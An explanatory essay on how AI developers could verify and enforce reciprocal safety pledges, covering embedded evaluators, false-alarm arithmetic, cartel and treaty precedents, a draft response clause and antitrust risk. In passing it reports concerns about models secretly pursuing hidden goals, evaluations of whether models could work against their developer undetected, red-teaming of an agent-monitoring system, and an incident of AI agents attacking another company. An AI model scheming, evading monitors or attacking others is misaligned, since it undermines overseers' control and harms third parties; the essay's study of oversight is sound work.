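Anyone can read a developer's safety framework, note when it releases a model, and look for the system card, which describes how the developer tested the model. This is enough to catch some lapses, including two from 2025 described in Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI*. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing its safety test results, and OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, although companies had promised the White House a report on every significant new public model. But the promise arguably didn't require a report on release day, and for weeks outsiders couldn't tell whether Google had skipped its tests or was slow to write them up.

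Rivals can also test one another's released models, as Anthropic and OpenAI did in August 2025 (PYMNTS, *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*). Anthropic found some concerning behaviour in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, especially around misuse, and OpenAI found that Claude 4 models did less well at resisting attempts to talk them out of their restrictions. Each company relaxed some of its outer safeguards for the exercise, so the tests covered the models without their full protection.

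Many safety commitments cover what companies do long before a release. Outsiders can't see when a company starts training a model, how well it protects the weights, or what it does with models it keeps for itself. *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer on internal deployment, warns that a company might use a model to automate its AI research without knowing that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals.

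An opinion article in The New Indian Express, *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, compares checking AI commitments with enforcing the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The treaty left out underground tests because other countries couldn't detect them from a distance. Similarly, a data centre training a new model looks much like one answering users' questions. Drafters who can't inspect companies should therefore limit commitments to actions that rivals can observe, such as publishing test results before release.

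Developers' own reports provide some of the missing information, but Amodei concedes that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### How often an alarm is right

Suppose Alder has a small team that reads Birch's publications, tests its models and talks to people who have left. Birch weakens its safeguards in 10% of quarters. The team raises an alarm in 80% of those quarters, but also in 10% of the quarters in which Birch has done nothing wrong. Over 1,000 quarters, that gives:

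| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch weakened | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Birch complied | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Only 80 of the 170 alarms (47%) are right. If every alarm released Alder from its promise, most of the releases would be mistakes. The absence of an alarm is much more reliable, since Birch complied in about 98% of the quarters without one.

Watching more rivals produces more false alarms. If Alder watches four rivals and all of them comply, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.9⁴, or 34%, in a quarter and 81% over a year. An alarm is also less likely to be right when the rival is more trustworthy. If Birch weakened its safeguards in 2% of quarters, an alarm about it would be right 14% of the time.

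A short formula shows how strong the evidence has to be:

*odds after the alarm* = *odds before* × (*share of lapses caught* ÷ *false alarm rate*)

The odds that Birch has weakened start at 1 to 9. The alarm multiplies them by 0.8 ÷ 0.1 = 8, raising them to 8 to 9. To be 90% sure, Alder needs odds of 9 to 1, so the evidence must be 81 times as likely if Birch has lapsed as if it hasn't. A team that catches 80% of lapses would need to keep its false alarm rate just under 1%.

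Alder can avoid most false alarms by requiring a second check to confirm the first. If the second check is as accurate as the first and makes its mistakes independently, a rival flagged by both has actually lapsed 88% of the time. Four compliant rivals would then set off a false double alarm in only about 4% of quarters. But Alder would miss 36% of real lapses instead of 20%. The checks also have to be separate, because two analysts who read the same misleading leak will make the same mistake.

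An alarm should therefore start an inquiry, and only the result of the inquiry should release a developer from its promise. OpenAI's 2025 clause comes close to this because it requires rigorous confirmation. Without an inquiry, a false alarm about Birch could lead Alder to weaken its safeguards, and Cedar's next alarm about Alder would then be accurate.

### Evaluators inside the company

People who work inside a company should catch more lapses and raise fewer false alarms. In September 2026, Amodei proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes and finished models. He called this the key step in verifying any promise to slow down, and compared the evaluators to the supervisors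 that regulators sometimes place inside banks. The evaluators would have offices, badges and company laptops, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*.

Anthropic committed to this immediately and OpenAI soon promised to do the same, but agreeing on terms was harder. Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings without editorial control. Yet The Indian Express, citing two people familiar with the talks, reported in *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on October 5. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't asking to approve the full text of reports.

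CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms that Anthropic announced on October 15. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements that Mowshowitz examines in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The main arrangements are these:

| Evaluator | What it examines | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Most of what Anthropic's own risk assessors can see, but not customer data, legal advice or model architecture | Its findings, with narrow redactions that it can dispute publicly |
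| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in one risk report | What Anthropic approves |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI without detection | Two reports, with redactions |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
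| Goodfire at OpenAI | Training runs and the inner workings of models | Some findings, though it works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

METR's six-person team at Anthropic comes closest to what Amodei proposed. The work at OpenAI is useful but much narrower, with four months for Apollo and six weeks for Transluce. A rival that had made a reciprocal promise would want to know whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, but Mowshowitz notes that none of the four groups is checking this.

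Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that OpenAI's evaluators also can't read the company's internal Slack messages, and that Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with employees who aren't on an approved list. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher whom OpenAI had recently fired, said the company had overpromised by offering employee-like access and wanted to walk that back quietly. OpenAI answered that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

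Anthropic, OpenAI and other major developers have signed a voluntary White House accord that commits them to using outside auditors. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that the companies keep considerable control over what outsiders can see and which risks they investigate.

The evaluators' independence is also in dispute. In a letter reported by The Straits Times in *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, more than 100 AI researchers said that, at a minimum, evaluators shouldn't be owned or governed by frontier developers, do other significant business with them, or accept payment that depends on what they find. Faculty, the Accenture business that Anthropic chose as its first embedded evaluator, seems to fail the second condition, because Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Anthropic also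 pays for Faculty's work, though it thinks the money should eventually come from a common pool or governments.

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it accepts free use of their models. Critics such as David Sacks point to its ties with Anthropic's staff and investors. Someone drafting a commitment could reduce these concerns by having all signers jointly choose each company's evaluator.

### Certifying compliance to a rival

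METR works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each of them whether the other is keeping a promise. But Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds its model architecture from METR, partly because evaluators may also work for other companies. The Indian Express reports that the companies have discussed having staff watch evaluators at work and barring them from working inside two developers at once.

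For a simple promise, an evaluator could probably certify compliance without revealing anything valuable. Birch's evaluator might send Alder one sentence, "Birch gave outside testers at least 30 days with every model it released this quarter", marked as confirmed, false or impossible to determine. Alder would learn nothing about how Birch trains its models. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes something similar for safety tests, where developers give their private tests to a third party that runs them and shares only the results.

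Some certificates would reveal more. If an evaluator confirmed that Birch hadn't begun training its next model, Alder could estimate when the model would come out. Not issuing a certificate can also reveal information. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) similarly warns staff that confirming they don't have access to something can reveal information. Evaluators should therefore issue certificates for every member on fixed dates, whether or not anything has happened.

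METR already keeps developers' secrets apart by using animal codenames for unreleased models and letting only the researchers on a project see its results. Its team inside Anthropic doesn't share its work even with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. Leaks are still possible. In August 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key it used to access public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they obtained no sensitive information. If developers insist on separate evaluators, the pledge should require all of them to use the same written test, so that "confirmed" has the same meaning for Alder and Birch.

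Evaluators also need permission to certify unfavorable findings. Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo is allowed to disclose that OpenAI refused an attestation. Someone drafting a commitment could require the certificate to read "impossible to determine" after any such refusal.

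### Audits, disclosure laws and chips

An audit is less intrusive than an embedded evaluator because the auditor reviews a company's claims at intervals instead of watching its work continuously. METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports this way, using evidence that isn't public. For a 2025 review, METR used a checklist to ask Anthropic to confirm assumptions that the company's argument depended on, but METR couldn't publish the answers. This procedure works well if the company is honest, but a company that intended to deceive its rivals could give false answers.

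Auditors sometimes publish unwelcome conclusions. In May 2026, METR concluded in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the risk from automated research was very low. Even short visits can be productive. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent someone to spend three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents, and they found several new weaknesses.

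But outsiders may have too little time to be thorough. Three researchers who investigated OpenAI agents' attack on the AI company Hugging Face in July had six days on site, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than human researchers'.

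Redactions can prevent a rival from checking an auditor's reasoning. For its November report on how fast Anthropic's AI was improving, METR analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. Redactions limited the detail METR could give, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that they made the work harder to check, but argued in a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speed-up would show others how to go faster. That is a reasonable defence, but the redactions mean Birch has to trust METR as well as Anthropic.

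Unlike voluntary audits, disclosure laws such as California's cover companies like Elm that would never sign a pledge. But companies write the disclosed documents themselves. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic wrote a separate framework to comply with California's law, and worries that a company could submit one document to the state and follow another. A drafter should check that the document covered by the law contains the safeguard that rivals are relying on.

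Compute-based verification would use records from chips and data centres to check how much computing a company does. This could work because training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips. In principle, tamper-resistant chips could log their activity, and inspectors could compare the logs with a list of all the chips a company owns. If Birch promised not to start a large training run before January, inspectors might be able to tell from the logs whether it had kept its promise.

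A pledge can't depend on this technology yet. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues urge the US to develop it faster so that parties who distrust each other can make agreements. Researchers quoted by Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, want international tracking of AI hardware to begin soon because delay will make it harder. Chip records also couldn't replace evaluators, because the records could show when a company trained a model but not whether it had tested the model carefully or protected it from theft.

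### A delay that nobody outside can confirm

Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model from November 2026 to January shows how hard verification can be even when a company announces what it is doing. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin, and that the company alone decides when its safety work is good enough. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Amodei promised to extend the delay if safety progress was unsatisfactory by January, which again leaves the judgment to Anthropic.

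Tech Trenches nevertheless believes that Anthropic did delay something. The prospectus Anthropic filed in October had already mentioned a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. This is decent evidence that the delay is real, though it doesn't establish the exact dates.

A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was making other sacrifices, such as moving researchers to safety work. Mathur puts the latest transfer at more than 100 employees. A transfer of that size would be hard to fake in front of the rest of the staff, so it makes Anthropic's account more believable. But Anthropic could have moved the staff without delaying the training run.

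METR's team may well be able to check the delay from inside Anthropic by comparing old schedules with the date training starts. It could also check the company's promise to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research on more capable ones. That promise exempts safety work, so someone has to judge which projects qualify. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei's essay says an evaluator could make this judgment, but it doesn't say that anyone will check the 14-day wait or publish a log.

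Even a perfect inspection of the schedules might not show rivals how long a delay to match, because a company could plan an unrealistically early start, miss it, and call the difference a safety measure. Birch would be better off asking for a promise that doesn't depend on Alder's private plans, such as "Alder will not begin training its next model until January 15 or until outside testers have confirmed that its security meets the agreed standard, whichever is later." An evaluator could certify that both conditions had been met without telling Birch anything else about the model.

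## Responding when a rival weakens its safeguards

Suppose an inquiry confirms that Dogwood has cut its outside testing from 30 days to 10. The other members of the pledge can respond in four main ways.

| Response | What Alder does | What it costs Dogwood | What the public gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release from all duties | May stop testing altogether | Its 20-day advantage, and possibly more | Perhaps no testing by anyone |
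| Proportionate step down | May cut its own testing to 10 days | Its 20-day advantage | 10 days from everyone |
| Penalty with safeguards intact | Keeps testing for 30 days, and joins the others in criticising or expelling Dogwood or cutting off its access to shared tools | Reputation, membership or access | Less testing from Dogwood only |
| No change | Keeps testing for 30 days | Nothing | Less testing from Dogwood only |

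The first two responses also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. If Alder copies Dogwood, the public faces two poorly tested models instead of one. Alder also becomes more likely to have an accident, be sued or lose cautious customers. Dogwood knows this, so it may doubt that Alder would follow through. The threat is most believable from a company that would like to test less anyway, so it deters rivals least when it comes from the companies that care most about safety. Cutting off Dogwood's access to shared tools avoids this problem.

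Self-protection is a better reason to allow a step down. Alder might refuse to sign a pledge that could leave it 20 days behind Dogwood on every release. Drafters should therefore rely mainly on penalties for deterrence, and allow a step down only as far as careful companies need it to join.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Members also have to decide how to respond when they can't be sure what a rival did. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, studied this problem for a cartel whose members secretly choose how much to produce. They all see the market price, but a low price could mean that a member overproduced or that demand fell.

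In their model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to ordinary competition for a fixed number of periods and then resume the cartel. A firm that overproduces earns more now but makes a price war more likely. The cartel holds together if the expected loss from a price war is at least as large as the gain.

No firm cheats in this equilibrium, yet price wars still happen whenever demand is low enough. The firms know that nobody cheated, but they have to fight the price war because cheating would become profitable if they ignored low prices.

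Green and Porter give an example in which a cartel has a 2.5% chance each week of triggering a price war that lasts ten weeks. The cartel colludes for 40 weeks on average before each price war, so it has about one a year. These figures are close to Porter's (1983) estimates in *A Study of Cartel Stability* for the Joint Executive Committee, an American railway cartel. Using weekly data from 1880 to 1886, Porter rejected the hypothesis that the railways never switched between colluding and competing.

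Later research partly supports the theory. Ellison (1994), in *Theories of Cartel Stability and the Joint Executive Committee*, re-examined the cartel and found "some support" for the theory's predictions. Mariuzzo and Walsh (2009), in *Corn Market Dynamics and the Joint Executive Committee (1880-1886)*, added commodity-market shocks, which Porter had left out, and traced the cartel's unstable periods to unexpected shocks.

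A safety pledge differs from this cartel in two ways. A price war gives customers cheaper freight, whereas a period of weaker safeguards puts the public at risk. The cartel in the model also can't tell which member cheated, so it has to punish them all, but AI developers can often identify the company they suspect, investigate it and penalise it alone.

The scores from the earlier example of repeated releases show how much an investigation helps. Alder gets 3 a quarter when everyone keeps their safeguards, 5 when it secretly weakens its own, and 1 when everyone has weakened theirs. Suppose an alarm makes all the members weaken their safeguards for a fixed number of quarters, and Alder cares about future quarters almost as much as this one.

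The alarm from the previous section catches 80% of lapses and goes off falsely in 10% of quarters. With this alarm, one quarter of retaliation is too short to deter Alder, but two are enough. Even if nobody cheats, false alarms will lead the members to weaken their safeguards in 2 of every 12 quarters, or about 17% of the time. If the members wait for a second, independent check before retaliating, they catch only 64% of lapses, but the false alarm rate falls to 1%. Two quarters of retaliation are still enough to deter Alder, and the members now weaken their safeguards because of false alarms only about 2% of the time.

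Green and Porter also note that a cartel may do best by restricting output less than a monopoly would, because its members then have less to gain by cheating and need fewer or shorter price wars. Companies might similarly be able to enforce a slightly less demanding safety pledge with milder punishments.

### Why it can pay to overlook a first offence

In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive* (2012), Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber tested how people handle this kind of uncertainty. They had 384 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in pairs at a Harvard laboratory. A player who cooperated lost 2 points, and the partner gained 3, 4, 5 or 8, depending on the session. After each round, the pair had a seven-in-eight chance of playing another.

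In the main sessions, the computer reversed each player's choice one time in eight. Players saw what their partner had done but not whether the partner had meant to do it. In other sessions, the computer reversed one choice in 16 or none.

When cooperation gave the partner 8 points, players overlooked a partner's first defection 66% of the time with the higher error rate and 77% with the lower one, compared with 42% without errors. After cooperation broke down and they began retaliating, they also returned to cooperating more often, in 32% of the relevant rounds with the higher error rate and 47% with the lower one, compared with 19% without errors.

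Fudenberg and colleagues then estimated which strategies the players were using and calculated what each would earn against that mix. These are some of the results with the higher error rate:

| Strategy | Points when cooperation gives 3 | Points when cooperation gives 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Always defect | 3.73 | 21.04 |
| Stop cooperating forever after one defection | 3.02 | 23.99 |
| Stop forever after three rounds in a row with a defection | 1.79 | 29.23 |
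| Copy the partner's last move | 2.40 | 29.01 |
| Retaliate only after two defections in a row | 1.53 | 29.67 |

Patient players did well when cooperation was valuable, mostly because they waited before retaliating. Even players who never forgave did nearly as well as the best if they waited for three bad rounds. When cooperation was worth little, players who always defected earned the most. FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a database of replications, records that Camerer and colleagues successfully replicated the study in 2016.

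However, if a player punishes only after two defections in a row, its partner can escape punishment by alternating between defecting and cooperating. Dogwood could similarly skip its tests on every second release. A drafter can prevent this by counting lapses over a whole year.

Slow responses can also encourage cheating. Friedman and Oprea found that being able to respond rapidly stabilises cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. A pledge can combine the advantages of fast and slow responses if it imposes penalties as soon as an investigator confirms a lapse, but makes members wait longer before they may lower their own safeguards. It should also require quick action on the poorly tested model itself, since a dangerous release can do harm that later cooperation can't undo.

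### The naval treaty of 1936

The Second London Naval Treaty is a useful precedent because its members used the clauses that let them relax its limits. Britain, the United States and France signed the treaty on March 25, 1936, to limit competition in warships. Japan had walked out of the negotiations that January.

The *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, reproduced by NavWeaps, limited battleships to 35,000 tons and their guns to a calibre of 14 inches. Calibre is the inside width of the barrel, and a wider barrel fires a heavier shell. The treaty dealt with Japan in two ways.

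The limit on guns would rise automatically from 14 to 16 inches if any party to the 1922 Washington naval treaty hadn't agreed to the 14-inch limit by April 1, 1937. Japan refused on March 27, according to documents listed by Cultural Japan, and the limit rose. The Washington treaty, which ibiblio reproduces, had already set a 16-inch limit, so Japan's refusal cancelled a stricter limit but left the rules no looser than before.

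The clause on tonnage was more open-ended. If an outsider authorised, built or acquired a ship over the limits, each member could depart from them as far as it thought its national security required. It first had to tell the others exactly what it planned and why, and the members had to try to keep departures to a minimum. Three months after the first such notice, every member was free to exceed the limits until the treaty expired, unless they had agreed otherwise. The clause set no maximum for departures and did not provide for restoring the old limits if the outsider changed its mind.

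On February 5, 1938, the three countries asked Japan for its building plans, and a week later Japan refused to reveal them. The three had no proof that Japan was building oversized ships, but they invoked the escalator clause at the end of March and agreed on June 30 to a new limit of 45,000 tons. Navy General Board, a naval history website, describes the clause as a hedge for cases where governments couldn't support an accusation with solid evidence.

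Their suspicions were right. In November 1937, Japan had begun building the battleship Yamato, which had 18-inch guns and displaced more than 60,000 tons. The United States went on to build ships of about 45,000 tons with 16-inch guns. Britain designed ships of about 40,000 tons but never finished one. When war broke out in Europe in September 1939, the treaty allowed countries at war to suspend their obligations.

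This partly supports the fear that an outsider sets the standard for everyone. Japan's refusals were enough to raise both limits, and the treaty gave the members no way to lower them again. But the members didn't match Japan. Their new tonnage limit was far below Yamato's size, and they kept the 16-inch limit on guns. The consultations seem to have helped, because without an agreement the members would have had no tonnage limit.

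The comparison probably exaggerates the danger for AI. Battleships fight other battleships, so a navy that ignored Yamato would have put its own sailors at risk. Alder's safeguards don't have to defeat Elm's, and Alder can often protect the public even when Elm is careless. We also can't tell whether the members would have kept to the lower limits without the escape clauses. With Japan rearming, they might equally have refused to sign.

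Another problem with automatic releases is that they favour whichever member has waited longest to commit itself. Britain began its first two King George V battleships on January 1, 1937, three months before the gun limit rose, and built them with 14-inch guns. The United States hadn't yet begun its new ships and could switch to 16-inch guns. AI developers could face the same problem if a clause released them from a costly safeguard soon after some of them had paid for it.

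After the limits lapsed, members still had to send one another the details of each new ship before starting to build it. Likewise, a developer that lowers a safeguard should keep reporting what it does.

### A model response clause

This draft uses the promise of 30 days' outside testing. The numbers are only illustrative.

1. **Notice.** A member that suspects another company on the agreed list of testing for less than 30 days sends its evidence to that company and to the pledge's investigator. Everyone else keeps testing for 30 days.
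2. **Finding.** The investigator reports within 30 days that the lapse is confirmed, false or impossible to determine. Only a confirmed lapse can lead to a step down. A member that obstructs the investigator loses access to shared tools until it cooperates.
3. **Penalty and cure.** A member with a confirmed lapse immediately forfeits a deposit. It has 30 days to withdraw the model, complete the missing tests and return to 30 days' testing. It gets only one chance to cure a lapse in any 12 months.
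4. **Step down.** If the company doesn't cure the lapse, each other member may reduce its own testing by up to half of that company's shortfall, for no more than 90 days. It must announce this publicly. A permitted step down doesn't count as a lapse.
5. **Floor.** No member may test for less than 20 days or reduce its security or its monitoring of its own AI systems.
6. **Restoration.** Members return to 30 days' testing when the 90 days end, or a week after the investigator confirms a cure, whichever comes first. They don't need to vote.
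7. **No repeats.** Members can't step down twice over the same lapse. A company that still hasn't cured it leaves the agreed list and loses any membership benefits.

Like OpenAI's 2025 clause, this one requires proof and a public announcement, but it adds a fixed floor and an end date. Without the rule that a permitted step down isn't a lapse, Alder's response to Dogwood could give Birch a reason to go lower, and the levels could keep falling.

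### Three cases

Suppose Cedar releases a model 12 days after announcing it, and Birch suspects that Cedar cut its tests short. The investigator finds that the alarm was false because testers had received the model under a codename three weeks before the announcement. Nobody lowers a safeguard, and the only harm is the expense of the inquiry and some ill feeling. Members might send notices to harass a rival, though, so the investigator should be able to charge a member for an inquiry if its notice lacked serious evidence.

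In one hypothetical case, a member called Dogwood tests its model for only 10 of the required 30 days because it wants to release before a competitor. The investigator confirms the lapse on day 30. Dogwood withdraws the model, gives testers the remaining 20 days and returns to compliance on day 50. No other member lowers its safeguards.

Dogwood still got its model to market early, so the deposit has to be large enough for the expected penalty to outweigh that benefit. If a lapse is worth 2 to Dogwood and the investigator catches 64% of lapses, the penalty must be more than about 3.1. The pledge could also reward members for reporting their own lapses by reducing the penalty. If the penalty is 3.5 but falls to 2.1 for self-reporting, a company that has already cut its tests is better off confessing than facing an expected penalty of 2.24, though it would have done better still by running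 the tests.

**A permanent outsider.** Elm never signed but is on the agreed list. It does no outside testing, has no deposit to lose and doesn't intend to change. The signatories may cut their own testing by half of Elm's shortfall, which would be 15 days, but the floor limits the cut to 10. They may test for 20 days instead of 30 from day 60 to day 150, when Elm leaves the list and the requirement returns to 30. Their average requirement over the year is about 27.5 days, whereas a clause that let them match Elm would have allowed them to stop testing permanently.

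The step down won't deter Elm, and its only real use here is to give the other members time to adjust. If they already know Elm will never join, they should leave Elm off the list and keep testing for 30 days throughout. The clause also can't stop Elm from winning the members' customers afterwards, so Alder will still need a reason to stay in the pledge.

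## Keeping the agreement within competition law

A pledge with an investigator, deposits and penalties is more believable than a press release, but it also looks more like a cartel. Competition law (antitrust law in the US) generally prohibits rivals from agreeing on how much to produce or when to sell it. If Alder, Birch and Cedar all hold their models back for 30 days of testing, their customers wait longer for better products, and some may sue.

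### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements between competitors, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". It applies only if at least two companies have agreed on something, so Alder can delay a model for as long as it likes if it decides alone.

Companies can make an illegal agreement without signing anything. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a cinema chain sent eight film distributors the same letter, naming all eight as recipients, asking them to impose conditions on cheaper cinemas. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement because the distributors went along with the plan knowing that the others had been asked too. But similar behaviour isn't enough by itself. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the Court rejected a complaint against telephone companies that had stayed out of one another's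 territories, because it contained too little to suggest that they had agreed to do so.

A reciprocal promise falls between these cases. If Alder writes "we will wait 30 days as long as Birch does" and Birch publishes the same sentence about Alder the next day, a plaintiff can argue that the first statement was an offer and the second an acceptance.

If there is an agreement, a court will usually judge it under the rule of reason, which weighs its benefits to competition against the harm. A few kinds of agreement are illegal *per se*, so the court won't consider any justification for them. These include price-fixing and, usually, agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks a court might treat a coordinated pause the same way. The law firm Holland & Knight gives the same warning about agreements to slow AI development, and thinks companies would be much safer investing jointly in safety research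 while each sets its own timetable.

One exception is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), in which the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to limits on televised college football because teams can't play football without some common rules. The NCAA, the college sports association that had imposed the limits, still lost.

### Why a safety motive may not help

The leading case on safety is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). An engineers' association had banned its members from competing on price, and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition is good for the public, so the association couldn't defend its ban by arguing that competition was harmful.

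In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), lawyers who represented poor defendants in Washington refused new cases until the city raised their fees. They argued that better pay would lead to better representation. The Supreme Court held that the boycott was illegal *per se*.

Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic to AI developers than to the engineers, because a catastrophe would mostly harm people who had never bought anything from the developers. A promise of 30 days' testing is also much narrower than a ban on price competition. But the Court objected to both the engineers' kind of argument and the breadth of their rule, so a developer would be unwise to rely on either difference.

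It might do better to argue that its pledge improves competition. Customers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and comparable test results would help them choose. That is a plausible defence of a common test, but a pause would be hard to defend this way, since customers have no new models to compare during one.

### Five designs, from least to most risky

This ranking is approximate, because the legality of each design depends on the facts.

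| Design | Example | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing threat information | Alder warns Birch about a new way to steal weights | Low, if they don't discuss products or prices |
| Common testing standard | An independent body publishes a test, and each developer sets its own release dates | Fairly low, unless the standard shuts out competitors |
| Parallel public promises | Alder and Birch separately announce 30 days' testing | Low if the decisions are truly separate, but higher if executives have discussed them |
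| Conditional pledge naming rivals | Alder will wait 30 days as long as Birch and Cedar do | High, especially once they reply |
| Agreed limit on pace | All three sign a contract not to train larger models for a year | Very high |

Antitrust concerns make AI companies nervous even about sharing information on threats. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* quotes testimony from the director of the Frontier Model Forum, a trade body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The director said members had been cautious about even discussing how to identify distillation, and hadn't discussed how to counter it at all.

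Common standards are legally safer if an independent body writes them and no company has to use them. In *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel conduit had packed a meeting with recruits to keep plastic conduit out of an influential electrical safety code. The Supreme Court refused to shield them from antitrust liability. A pledge that denied Elm access to chips or essential testing tools could raise a similar problem, so drafters need to be careful with benefits that only members get.

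Felstead considers separate contracts with a shared auditor easier to defend than a direct agreement to pause, but a failed test at Birch would still stop work at Alder. This design probably belongs between the last two rows.

### What the safer wording costs

Felstead points out that the terms that make a pause effective also prove that an agreement exists. A plaintiff could prove the agreement almost entirely from the model response clause, where the agreed list identifies the participants, the 30-day rule states the restriction, and the deposit shows that they meant to enforce it.

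The safest wording for Alder is a promise that mentions nobody else: "We will give outside testers 30 days with every model that might help with biological weapons." Birch can make the same promise if it chooses. But neither can then enforce the other's promise, so each has to rely on the other's reputation and the prospect of future releases.

Alder can recover some credibility by binding itself to somebody other than a rival. It could put the 30 days into its contracts with customers, or give a charity a deposit to keep if testers report a shorter period. Neither step requires an agreement with Birch. The law therefore pushes developers from reciprocal commitments towards unilateral ones. Weakening can't spread from one company to another through unilateral commitments, but fewer companies may be willing to make them.

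The potential damages are large because successful plaintiffs can recover three times their loss. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for AI subscriptions, and a court finds that a six-month pact made those subscriptions 10% less valuable. The loss is $120 million, so damages come to $360 million. Each company in the pact can be liable for the full amount. The $10 million bonus considered earlier would cover less than 3% of that.

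### The lawsuit over the September statements

Four consumers filed the first prominent competition lawsuit over pacing AI development on September 18, 2026, six days after Amodei's essay on the subject. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of illegally agreeing to slow development. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* reports that the plaintiffs pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini and want to represent other subscribers nationwide. They ask a federal court in California for triple damages and an order stopping the alleged coordination.

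*The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) explains that the complaint presents Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' public support as the acceptance. The complaint also cites his request for a narrow antitrust waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk. It uses no leaked emails or confidential witnesses. Two days after the essay, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company didn't need to wait for an exemption. The next day, its policy chief said OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

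Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit* reports that the plaintiffs call the alleged agreement a "shortcut" that replaces each company's own accountability. They don't claim that the companies invented their safety concerns.

The public statements are weaker evidence than the private contact. An executive can praise an essay without promising to delay anything, and one of its main proposals, embedded evaluators, doesn't limit output. Several weeks of joint work could be more damaging if the companies discussed release dates, but they may have discussed only security. The plaintiffs would also need to show that any agreement left subscribers worse off. Amodei later described Anthropic's measures as unilateral, which may help the company because a unilateral delay doesn't violate section 1.

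In October the plaintiffs opposed SpaceXAI's attempt to separate itself from the case and invoke arbitration (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). The judge refused to separate SpaceXAI (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*, published on November 16). That procedural decision doesn't settle whether the companies made an agreement or whether it would be illegal.

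Developers also face the opposite demand. On November 12, nonprofits asked a California state court to freeze advanced AI development at five companies, including all four defendants in *Buist* (Atkins, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*).

### What officials say, and what protection already exists

Antitrust officials have mostly said that developers don't need special treatment. An analysis published by Mondaq collects their remarks from September:

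- Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said that regulation plus an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that it would protect the leading companies from competition.
- Stanley Woodward, who was running the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, thought existing law could accommodate safety work. He offered a meeting to any developer with a concern.
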